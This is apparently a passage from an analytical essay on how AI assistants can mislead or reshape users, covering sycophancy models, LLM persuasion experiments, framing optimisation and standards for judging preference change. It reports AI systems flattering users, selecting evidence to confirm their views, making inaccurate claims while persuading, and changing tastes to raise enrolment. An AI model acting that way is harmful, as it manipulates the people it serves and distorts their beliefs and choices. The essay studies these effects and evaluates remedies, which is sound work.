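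The paper also studies an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its claims but not how often it does so. She starts with every value of π between 0 and 1 equally likely, and learns about π and the disputed fact together. For her the bound holds only on average over that prior:

∫₀¹ P(she becomes 99% sure | claim false, π) dπ ≤ 1/99.

The rate can be higher for a particular π, but only if it is lower for other values. Even if she were never misled outside a range covering a tenth of the possible values, she would be misled within that range at most about 10 per cent of the time on average.

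The simulations are consistent with this. Informed users reached false certainty much less often than naive ones at every π. When the bot could invent claims, their rate of false certainty was significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but fell once π reached 0.6 as users detected the sycophancy. When the bot was sycophantic but factual, the rate was significantly above the baseline for π of 0.2 and higher, and informed users did worse than with the inventing bot. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to detect than inventions. An inventing sycophant agrees with the user every time, whereas a factual one can support a true opinion 84 per cent of the time and a false one 64 per cent, compared with 60 and 40 per cent for an impartial bot.

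Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, whom the prosecutor influences even though she knows the strategy. The comparison is fair, but the bot has little room to influence the user, because the user's average rate can't exceed about 1 per cent. Small rates still matter for widely used products. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who noted that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

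Real sycophancy also includes a lot of praise, which the model leaves out. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) finds that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages and sometimes dismissed counter-evidence.

### Agreeable examples in an experiment

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, start from a similar idea. A user gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h), picks one, h\*, according to those probabilities, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot then produces an example d as though h\* were true, and she treats it as independent evidence. Averaged over h\* and d, her new probability for h is

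Σ_d [p(d | h) p(h) / Σ_h′ p(d | h′) p(h′)] × Σ_h\* p(d | h\*) p(h\*) = Σ_d p(d | h) p(h) = p(h),

because the sum over h\* cancels the denominator. Users' average beliefs don't move, yet each user grows more certain. If 100 users give a course a 0.3 chance of suiting them, then in the long run about 30 become sure that it does and 70 become sure that it doesn't, regardless of the facts. A developer who monitored only average beliefs would see nothing wrong.

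To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, with GPT-5.1 supplying the examples. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
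|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version was instructed to praise participants' thinking, and 11.8 per cent of the participants who used it found the rule. People using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those using the one instructed to confirm their guesses. Someone who thinks the rule is "even numbers increasing by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, but may well feel that she has learned something.

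Examples chosen to contradict participants led fewer of them to the rule than random examples did. An assistant that always argues against the user is still selecting evidence by the user's opinion, so the evidence it shows may be a poor substitute for a representative sample. Some of the comparisons are uncertain, though. The contradicting and confirming groups did not differ significantly in how many participants found the rule, and 16 per cent of the random group gave no final confidence rating, against 2 per cent of the confirming group. The task was also abstract, and nobody had strong views about it beforehand.

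### The number of claims and their accuracy

When a chatbot argues for one side, much of its persuasive effect comes from the number of claims it makes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, mostly with another language model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

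Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

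Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 per cent were accurate. In the conditions predicted to be most persuasive, models made 22 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent were inaccurate.

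The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also didn't add to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

People who correctly understood such a chatbot might still change their minds about any one issue if its case was better than they had expected. Across hundreds of issues, the cases that were better than expected and those that were worse should roughly cancel out. But opinions moved towards the assigned side by 9.4 points in the average condition. This suggests that many participants didn't fully allow for how easily a chatbot can find another argument for either side, although they were rating their agreement on a scale, not giving probabilities.

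Consistent with the earlier findings, a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that models were more persuasive than even champion debaters. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held a model to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether they felt lied to. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

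### Framing as a shifted prior

A sender can also mislead a receiver before she sees any evidence. In *Information Design With Large Language Models*, the sender first chooses a framing, such as a slogan, without reference to the state. The framing sets the receiver's prior, and she updates correctly on the sender's messages, which depend on the state.

In the course example, the true chance of a good match is 0.3. Suppose a cheerful description raises her prior to q, and the assistant then uses the disclosure policy that is best for itself. It can recommend an unsuitable course with probability up to q/(1 − q), and she will still follow its advice.

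| Her prior after the framing | Unsuitable courses recommended | Enrolment rate | Her actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 43% | 60% | 0.70 |
| 0.35 | 54% | 68% | 0.62 |
| 0.40 | 67% | 77% | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |

Any framing that raises her prior leaves her worse off than silence would, even if she knows the disclosure policy exactly and calculates perfectly. She has no reason to suspect this, because by her own calculation she is at least as well off as before.

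The paper's main theorems show that the sender's problem is hard. If the disclosure policy is fixed, a tiny change in the receiver's prior can transform the outcome. Under the 3/7 policy, a framing that left her prior at 0.29 instead of 0.3 would make her ignore recommendations, and enrolment would fall from 60 per cent to zero. The paper proves that, for almost all payoffs, such jumps occur whenever some message can arise in every state. It also proves that finding the best framing for a fixed policy is NP-hard, even if the sender can predict the effect of every framing perfectly.

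Choosing the framing and the policy together is easier than choosing the framing alone, so a developer has an easier task if it tunes an assistant's tone and its choice of evidence together. The sender's best payoff then changes gradually with the receiver's prior, at least while she considers every state possible, so a small error in predicting the effect of the wording lowers that payoff only slightly. If framing can produce any prior, and the sender cares only about which action she takes, the sender can simply choose wording that makes its preferred action look best to her and then disclose nothing, as in the table's last row. If framing can produce only some priors, the paper gives an approximation method that is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exhaustive search.

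The paper tests joint optimisation on an invented outdoor clothing brand that wants to attract fashion-conscious shoppers. The slogan and product description are the framing, and discounts are the messages. One language model wrote the text, another estimated what shoppers would believe after reading it, a third checked it for false claims, and a standard solver found the best discount policy. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 both started with text from the real brand Patagonia and improved on it, Claude more than GPT-5.2.

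These shoppers were simulated. The researchers compared the models' estimates with the judgements of 55 people, and GPT-5.2's estimates were very close. But this comparison covered only the original Patagonia text, and the researchers asked those people how a target customer would see the products. Only GPT-5.2 estimated the effect of the optimised slogans, so the case study doesn't show that the slogans would change real shoppers' beliefs. The accuracy check also penalised false statements but not omissions, and the writing model was told that leaving information out can help.

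### Factuality rules, warnings and balanced samples

A rule against false claims does some good. In the model of sycophancy, it cuts a naive user's risk from 50 to 15 per cent when every reply is sycophantic, and it raises the highest level of sycophancy she can recover from, from 17 to 42 per cent. That limit is still below the rough estimate of 50 to 70 per cent for leading models. In the political experiments, false claims added little to persuasion, so a model that made the same number of claims, all of them true, would probably persuade people just as well, though they would come away with fewer false beliefs about particular facts. The rule does nothing about framing, because a slogan like "Where style meets substance", which GPT-5.2 wrote for the clothing brand, makes no claim that anyone can check.

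A warning is meant to turn naive users into informed ones. If it succeeded completely, the 1/99 bound would apply, at least on average. But the informed user in the model knows exactly how a sycophantic bot selects its claims, which is much more than a notice that "this chatbot may be sycophantic" could teach. Chandra and colleagues describe two people who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy and kept spiralling. They also cite studies in which some users noticed the flattery and welcomed it. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to reduce persuasion either. Even when a warning works, informed users who face a very sycophantic bot learn to discount it and stay near their prior, so they avoid the falsehood but don't learn the truth.

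Balanced sampling changes the assistant instead of the user. If the assistant selects evidence without regard to which way it points, the naive user's assumption becomes true and the 1/99 bound applies to her, even if she has never thought about how assistants choose what to show. This is the most promising of the three remedies, and five times as many people found the rule when shown random examples as when shown the ordinary chatbot's examples.

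The assistant can choose which questions matter to the user, such as how much homework a course involves, as long as it chooses them before looking at the answers and then reports whatever it finds. An evaluator could test this by giving the assistant the same record twice, once with a user who says she expects to love the course and once with one who says she expects to hate it. If the two users see different facts, the assistant is selecting facts based on what the user expects. The nearest equivalent safeguard for framing is probably to begin with the base rate, for example that three in ten similar people enjoy the course.

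Balanced sampling needs a well-defined pool to sample from, and the pool itself may be slanted. Course reviews are such a pool, but people who dropped out may not have written any. It is much less clear what would count as a random sample of the considerations for and against becoming a teacher. Balanced evidence also would not remove every kind of sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that deferring to a user's false claims, overpraising her work and endorsing her personal judgements may be distinct failures, so fixing the deference may not fix the other two. Someone who is still working out what she wants is especially vulnerable to having her personal judgements endorsed, because she has few facts to check them against.

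## Messages that change preferences instead of beliefs

A naive user misreads the evidence, but what she wants stays the same throughout. Bayesian persuasion takes this for granted. After a message m, the receiver has posterior μₘ and picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ μₘ(ω) u(a, ω).

The message enters this formula only through μₘ. Two messages that leave her with the same beliefs must therefore lead to the same choice, however different they sound. The list of actions is fixed too. Bayesian persuasion covers only one of the three ways to influence people that Kamenica distinguishes, which is giving them information. The other two are changing their incentives and making something easier for them to do.

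An assistant's message may change both what a user believes and what she values. If the assistant praises lifelong learners so warmly that she comes to value being enrolled for its own sake, her payoffs depend on the message as well as on the action and the state. The limits on persuasion that apply when messages change only beliefs then no longer hold.

### How a new taste lifts enrolment above 60 per cent

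In the course example, the user's prior is 0.3 and she enrols only if her belief reaches 0.5, so no disclosure policy can raise enrolment above 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. Suppose a message also adds t to her payoff from enrolling, whether or not the course suits her. She then enrols if p + t ≥ 1 − p, so the belief she needs falls to (1 − t)/2.

The assistant, which earns only from enrolments, combines this message with whatever disclosure policy is then best for it:

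| Added value t | Belief she needs | Highest enrolment rate | Payoff by her old preferences | Payoff by her new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 67% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 75% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.30 | 1.10 |

At t = 0.4, her prior is already high enough for her to enrol, so the assistant gets everyone to enrol without telling them anything about the course. Staying out would give her 0.7 by either her old or her new preferences. For t up to 0.4, she therefore gains nothing even by her new preferences, and she loses up to 0.4 by her old ones. At t = 0.8, the assistant has helped her by one set of preferences but not by the other.

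### What a breach of the limit proves

If an evaluator finds that 80 per cent of users enrol, some assumption in the model has failed, but not necessarily the one about preferences. Naive users who took selected reviews at face value all enrolled eventually, with their tastes unchanged. Enrolment can also exceed 60 per cent because a framing raises the user's prior, or because of an honest difference of opinion about the starting odds, which Alonso and Câmara analyse in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*.

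The evaluator may also have the wrong limit. The basic model assumes that everyone knows the receiver's preferences, and *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) examines what happens to the model's results without that assumption. If users had always been willing to enrol at 0.45, the true limit would be 67 per cent, and an evaluator who assumed 0.5 could mistakenly find a breach.

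An assistant can also change preferences while enrolment stays under the limit. Suppose it says nothing about the course but gives half its users an added value of 0.4. Enrolment is then 50 per cent, and every enrolment comes from a change of taste. Cautious updating can also hide an effect on preferences. Under the 3/7 policy, a user who moves only nine-tenths of the way to the correct posterior, like the biased receiver that Pan and colleagues study, ends up at 0.48 and does not enrol. If close to 60 per cent of such users enrol anyway, the assistant is probably doing more than informing them.

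An evaluator learns more by asking users about their beliefs than by counting enrolments. The average probability users report will be above 0.3 if they have misread the evidence in the course's favour, but still 0.3 if only their tastes have changed. The evaluator can then correct their beliefs and see who withdraws. A naive user who learns that her real chance is 0.35 will withdraw, while one with an added value of 0.4 will stay. This test works only if users believe the correction and can still withdraw easily.

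### Four ways to come to want a course

Suppose the course teaches the cello, and a user who had no interest in it on Monday wants to enrol on Friday. This change has several possible explanations.

She may have learned a fact about the course, such as that the classes are small. Or she may have borrowed a cello for an evening and discovered that she loves playing it, as she would have at any time in the past ten years. The state includes how well the course suits her, so in both cases she has learned about the state, and the 60 per cent limit applies.

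She may instead have learned of an option that had never occurred to her, such as a one-month trial. Suppose the trial is worth 0.9 to her if the course suits her and 0.8 if it doesn't, because she can leave early. Its average value is 0.83, compared with 0.7 for staying out, so every user takes it. If the college counts trials as enrolments, the rate is 100 per cent, although nobody's tastes or beliefs about the course have changed. These users are also better off by the preferences they always had, so a rate above the limit can be good for users.

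Finally, she may have acquired a new taste. After the assistant has spent days telling her how admirable musicians are, she wants to be a cellist whether or not she enjoys the lessons.

| What happened | What changes in the model | Does the 60% limit hold? | How she sees Monday's indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned a fact about the course | Her beliefs | Yes | She was missing information |
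| Learned her own fixed taste | Her beliefs | Yes | She didn't know herself |
| Became aware of an option | Her list of actions | No | She overlooked something |
| Acquired a new taste | Her payoffs | No | It was right for her at the time |

Discovering a taste and acquiring one are the hardest to tell apart. A person who spends an evening with a borrowed cello and loves playing it may be unable to say whether she already had that taste or acquired it that evening.

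### Stigler and Becker's redescription

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They think economists who explain behaviour by a change of taste have stopped looking for an explanation.

They assume that people's tastes are for things like music appreciation, which people produce for themselves from time, purchases and skill, rather than for concerts or cello lessons as such. Music appreciation is M = M(T, S), where T is time spent on music and S is "consumption capital", the skill in appreciating music that a person builds up by listening. Suppose an hour of a listener's time is worth £10 to her and at first produces one unit of appreciation. After a year of practice it produces two, so the price of a unit has fallen from £10 to £5. She consumes more of it, as she would if the price of anything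 else had halved, but her taste for appreciation hasn't changed.

Harmful addictions reverse the process. Each dose of heroin lowers the user's capacity for euphoria, so she needs more heroin to feel the same euphoria. If this only slightly reduces the amount of euphoria she seeks, she uses more heroin and gets less euphoria.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising in the same way. A jewellery buyer wants prestige, and an advertisement raises how much prestige she thinks each piece gives her. If she comes to think a £100 necklace provides 1.25 units of prestige instead of 1, the price of a unit drops to £80. In their account, the knowledge behind her new estimate can be "real or fancied".

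That concession matters for an assistant because fancied knowledge, unlike real knowledge, doesn't have to satisfy Bayes plausibility, so an advertiser can make everyone overrate the necklace at once. Consumption capital causes a different problem. If practice makes lessons more rewarding, it changes the payoff from enrolling, even if the underlying taste for music appreciation stays the same. In Kamenica's terms, the assistant has made enjoyment easier to produce instead of providing information. A developer could therefore accept all of Stigler and Becker's argument and still have an assistant that pushes enrolment to 100 per cent.

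Gene Callahan objected in Mises Daily in 2001 that Stigler and Becker had ruled out changes of taste by definition. The objection has some force, because one can redescribe any single choice as learning, given enough freedom to choose the hidden variables. If a user acts as though enrolling were worth 0.4 more to her, one can always say she has learned that being a student is 0.4 better than she had thought. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and ask economists to judge it by how much it explains.

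### When choices can tell learning from a change of taste

Choices can still separate the two if the observer sees many people or asks them in advance.

Bayes plausibility provides a way to test, across many users, whether messages are changing preferences instead of beliefs. If users are learning about a fixed taste and understand how the sender chooses its messages, their estimates of that taste should not rise on average. If most of them slightly raise their estimate of how much they like the cello, a few must lower theirs by a lot. When nearly everyone moves in the direction the sender intended, with no large moves the other way to offset this, either they have misread the message or it has changed what they want.

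An experiment on moral judgement comes close to this test. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared people who talked to a chatbot designed to make their judgements stricter, people who talked to one designed to make them more lenient, and a control group. At three points in time, the researchers measured how immoral people thought various acts were and how much punishment they thought the acts deserved. The chatbots shifted people's moral values in the intended direction, and the shift persisted. Since the researchers chose the direction, the shifts can't all be people discovering what they had valued all along. But the results don't rule out naive learning, because someone may judge an act more harshly after hearing a one-sided account of the harm it does.

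A sharper test is to ask the user, before the cello evening, whether the college should enrol her if she comes home keen. If she expects the evening to reveal a fixed taste, she should say yes, because keenness will be evidence that the course suits her. If she expects it to give her a taste she doesn't now want, she may say no, and may even pay to stay at home, whereas in the basic model she would never pay to avoid free information. Present bias can also make her answer differ from her later choice, so the evaluator should check whether the difference remains when the course starts months after the decision.

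The length of a message is a weaker clue. People learn to appreciate music through practice, so a two-minute message that teaches nothing shouldn't add to that skill. If the message has a large effect anyway, it more likely gave the person imagined knowledge or a new taste.

### When beliefs themselves are pleasant or painful

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) distinguish belief-based models of persuasion from preference-based ones in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence. Some models lie between the two because the receiver's beliefs affect her payoffs directly.

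Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, ask what a benevolent sender should tell someone whose state of mind matters to her in itself. In place of u(a, ω) they write u(a, ν), where ν is her posterior. An example in Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), the working version, shows how this can overturn full disclosure. The receiver must guess whether the state is 0 or 1. She loses the squared error of her guess but also likes uncertainty, with strength k. Her best guess is ν, which leaves an average squared error of ν(1 − ν), the variance of her belief. Her payoff is therefore

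kν(1 − ν) − ν(1 − ν) = (k − 1)ν(1 − ν).

This is convex if k is below 1, so the sender should tell her everything. It is concave if k is above 1, so the sender should tell her nothing.

Someone who dislikes information may still want it if they can act on it. In one of Lipnowski and Mathevet's examples, a speaker would rather not hear about embarrassing typos in his slides just before a talk, unless he has a computer to correct them. They prove that when people dislike information in itself, the sender can do as well as possible by simply recommending an action. For example, a doctor might recommend a treatment without giving the odds.

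Another of their examples is a person who feels discomfort whenever her beliefs move away from where they started. In the course example, suppose her discomfort is c times the distance between her belief and its starting point of 0.3. Full disclosure improves her choice by 0.3 and moves her belief by 0.42 on average, so it is worthwhile if c is below about 0.71. If c is higher, silence is best. No partial policy beats both, which fits their advice to tell such people everything or nothing.

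In all these cases, her tastes are stable and she updates correctly. In the course example, the discomfort is also the same whether she enrols or not, so she still needs a belief of 0.5 to enrol, and the 60 per cent limit still holds. But her discomfort weakens the case for disclosure by giving the assistant a respectable reason to keep quiet, which can also serve as an excuse. A developer who wants to rely on this reason should have evidence that the user herself dislikes knowing, not just that users give higher ratings when they hear less.

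In the model of *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (2026), the receiver's attitude to risk also depends on her posterior, and the sender designs the evidence to produce the revisions it wants. Although her beliefs must still average to the prior, her average attitude to risk can differ from the one she started with. A sender could therefore make people more willing to take risks, on average, with entirely accurate evidence.

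### Recommendations that are costly to ignore

In the standard model, a recommendation such as "you should enrol" only conveys the evidence behind it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) drop that assumption in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a person who wrongly goes against a recommendation suffers an extra loss. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may face criticism if the defendant reoffends. Nobody reviews a private user's decisions in this way, but she may blame herself more for a mistake if the assistant had warned her against it.

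Suppose the user is worse off by an extra Δ if she rejects the assistant's recommendation and the course would have suited her. She then enrols when p is at least 1/(2 + Δ). If Δ is 1, this threshold falls to a third, and the assistant can reach 90 per cent enrolment. If Δ is 4/3, she follows the recommendation even when the assistant gives it to everybody and it therefore contains no information. A list of facts that left her with the same beliefs wouldn't have this effect, unless she read a recommendation into it. Replacing messages with recommended actions therefore makes a difference here, although it makes none in the basic model.

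An assistant whose only goal is her welfare can also harm her. Suppose a course is equally likely to suit her or not. After a trial lesson, her own judgment is right 80 per cent of the time, and the assistant's is right 60 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the assistant has only a 27 per cent chance of being right, so she should trust herself. But suppose a mistake is normally a loss of 1 to her, and a mistake made against the assistant's advice is a loss of 3, whether she takes a course that doesn't suit her or skips one that does. When they disagree, her expected loss is then about 0.82 if she ignores the advice and 0.73 if she follows it. She therefore follows it every time, and her accuracy drops from 80 to 60 per cent.

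McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every recommendation policy is worse than giving no recommendation. They suggest giving the more distorting recommendation less often and adding a neutral "don't know" when the algorithm is unsure. This conflicts with the advice for people who dislike information, who do best with a bare recommendation. It is hard with either method to help a user who dreads both the details and the blame.

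McLaughlin and Spiess leave the extra loss out of their welfare measure, so they treat her fear of blame as a distortion. If the regret is real suffering, one could argue for including it in the measure.

### Advertising judged by the tastes it creates

Whether an assistant steers a user depends on whether it leaves her worse off, and "worse off" has no single meaning once a message changes her preferences. Some conduct still counts as steering by both her old and new preferences. For example, the user with an added value of 0.8 who enrols without hearing anything about the course gets 0.3 by her old preferences and 1.1 by her new ones. If the assistant had told her the facts, she would have enrolled only on a suitable course and got 1.0 and 1.24 respectively. Whatever we think of her new taste, the assistant's silence after she acquired it left her worse off by both sets of preferences.

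The new taste itself is harder to judge. Dixit and Norman (1978) argued in *Advertising and Welfare* that someone can accept the preferences a successful advertisement creates without having to approve of the advertisement. They found that markets produce too much taste-changing advertising even if welfare is judged by post-advertising tastes and includes the resulting monopoly profits.

One can see why by comparing the firm's gain with society's. Suppose a small campaign raises a course's price by dp. With x for the number of places sold, the firm's profit includes x dp, the extra money from people who would have bought anyway. That money only moves from buyers to the firm, so

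change in welfare = change in profit − x dp.

For example, a college sells 1,000 places. A £900 campaign lets it raise the price by £1 and sell 20 more places, each at a £20 margin. Its profit rises by £1,000 + £400 − £900 = £500. Judged by the new tastes, welfare falls by about £900 − £400 = £500.

In a comment on the paper, Shapiro (1980) argued that this analysis fails with more than one consumer because it assumes that the places were already going to the people who value them most by the new tastes. Suppose Ann has a place and Bea doesn't, and after the campaign Ann values it at £50 and Bea at £70. Moving the place to Bea is worth £20 by the new tastes, and Dixit and Norman leave out such gains. So a profitable campaign can meet the later standard, but profit alone doesn't show that it does.

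### Eight standards and three messages

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways of judging an AI system that can change what a person wants. They extend the usual model of sequential decisions by letting the person's reward function, which scores each step, change over time and respond to the system's actions.

The standards differ in whose preferences do the scoring:

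- Initial reward uses her preferences at the start throughout.
- Final reward uses her preferences at the end throughout.
- Real-time reward scores each moment by her preferences at that moment.
- Myopic reward does the same but looks only one step ahead.
- Natural shifts reward uses the preferences she would have had without the system.
- Constrained real-time reward forbids any change to how her preferences would have developed.
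- Privileged reward picks one set of preferences as correct.
- ParetoUD permits a policy only if every set of preferences she could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then rules out any policy that another permitted one beats by some preferences and matches by the rest.

To see how much they disagree, suppose a user is deciding whether to take a year of cello lessons and can't withdraw once she starts. Without the assistant, she won't enrol and her tastes won't change, which counts as 0 a month. The assistant can get her to enrol with a message that changes her tastes from the second month on. Consider three such messages, each for a different user.

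In the flattery case, the assistant convinces a user that she is a born musician. Each month of lessons is worth −1 by her old tastes, because she would rather have kept her evenings free, but 2 by her new ones. In the encouragement case, the user would enjoy lessons, which are worth 1 a month by her old tastes, but she wouldn't have got round to enrolling on her own. Once she starts, she comes to love them, and they are worth 2 a month by her new tastes. In the ambition case, the assistant urges on a user who longs to be a cellist. Lessons are worth 2 a month by her old tastes, but practicing makes her hate them, so they are worth −1 a month by her new ones.

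| Standard | Flattery | Encouragement | Ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | No (−12) | Yes (12) | Yes (24) |
| Final reward | Yes (24) | Yes (24) | No (−12) |
| Real-time reward | Yes (21) | Yes (23) | No (−9) |
| Myopic reward | No (−1) | Yes (1) | Yes (2) |
| Natural shifts reward | No (−12) | Yes (12) | Yes (24) |
| Constrained real-time reward | No | No | No |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the tastes chosen | Yes, by old or new tastes | Depends on the tastes chosen |
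| ParetoUD | No | Yes | No |

Initial reward protects the first user from flattery but lets the assistant push the third into a year that she will hate. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would dislike the life. Initial reward can also lock people into their initial preferences. If a therapy client begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a chatbot that serves those preferences will encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

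Under final reward, the assistant may change people as long as they end up content. Real-time reward is nearly as permissive, because later months soon make up for the flattered user's bad first month. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement come close to real-time reward, and that standard training on human feedback resembles final reward. A short horizon doesn't solve the problem, since clickbait brings reward immediately and reduces the user's trust only later.

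ParetoUD probably gives the verdicts that most people would give on these three messages, but its weakness is that it allows very little. A good teacher who wins over a reluctant pupil could produce the same payoffs as the flattery, and ParetoUD would rule out the teaching too. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a system that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist. The influence can look desirable if the story changes and the payoffs stay the same, so payoffs alone don't determine which changes are legitimate.

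### Weights, ideals and endorsement

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes weighing the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves against each other, as one might weigh the interests of different people. With weight w on the old tastes, flattery is acceptable if −12w + 24(1 − w) is positive, or w is below 2/3. Ambition is acceptable if w is above 1/3. With equal weights, all three messages are therefore acceptable, including the two that one self would regret. The method also needs a common scale for the two selves' preferences. If flattery left the user twice as enthusiastic, at 4 a month, it would be unacceptable only if w were at least 0.8.

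An idealised standard is based on what the user would want if she knew both lives and had thought carefully about them. It can distinguish flattery from teaching, because a flattered user might lose interest in music once she understood that she wasn't a born musician, while a teacher's pupil would still love playing. But somebody has to work out what the idealised user would want, and an assistant that acted on its own answer could override both what the actual user wants now and what she will want later.

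More recent work tends to combine several tests. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes constraints that include limits on influence, honest treatment of evidence and the person's endorsement on reflection. It presents these as value judgements that others could reasonably replace, and argues that the constraints should become stricter as a system's influence grows. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that people are more likely to trust an assistant that follows their values closely, which gives it more power to shape those values. An assistant may also gain an incentive to make people more predictable. The paper nevertheless rejects freezing preferences.

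*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, turns such ideas into rules for classifying those conversations. It doesn't count a change of values as a distortion if the user reflects on the model's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result authentically represents her. It also doesn't count helping her articulate values she already held. These rules suit someone whose preferences are still forming, because they leave room for her to change. But a thoroughly flattered user may also feel that her new values are authentic. Wu's participants mostly failed to notice when their recorded choices had been swapped, which suggests that such feelings are weak evidence of authenticity.

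A developer could have the assistant ask for the user's endorsement both before and after the change. The assistant would tell her how people like her usually change after a year of lessons and ask whether she would welcome that, then ask again once she had started. Encouragement would pass both checks, and flattery would fail the first. Ambition would fail only the second, when she had already begun to hate the lessons, so the second check protects her only if she can still quit. The one-month trial may be more useful to her than any prediction the assistant can make about her future tastes.
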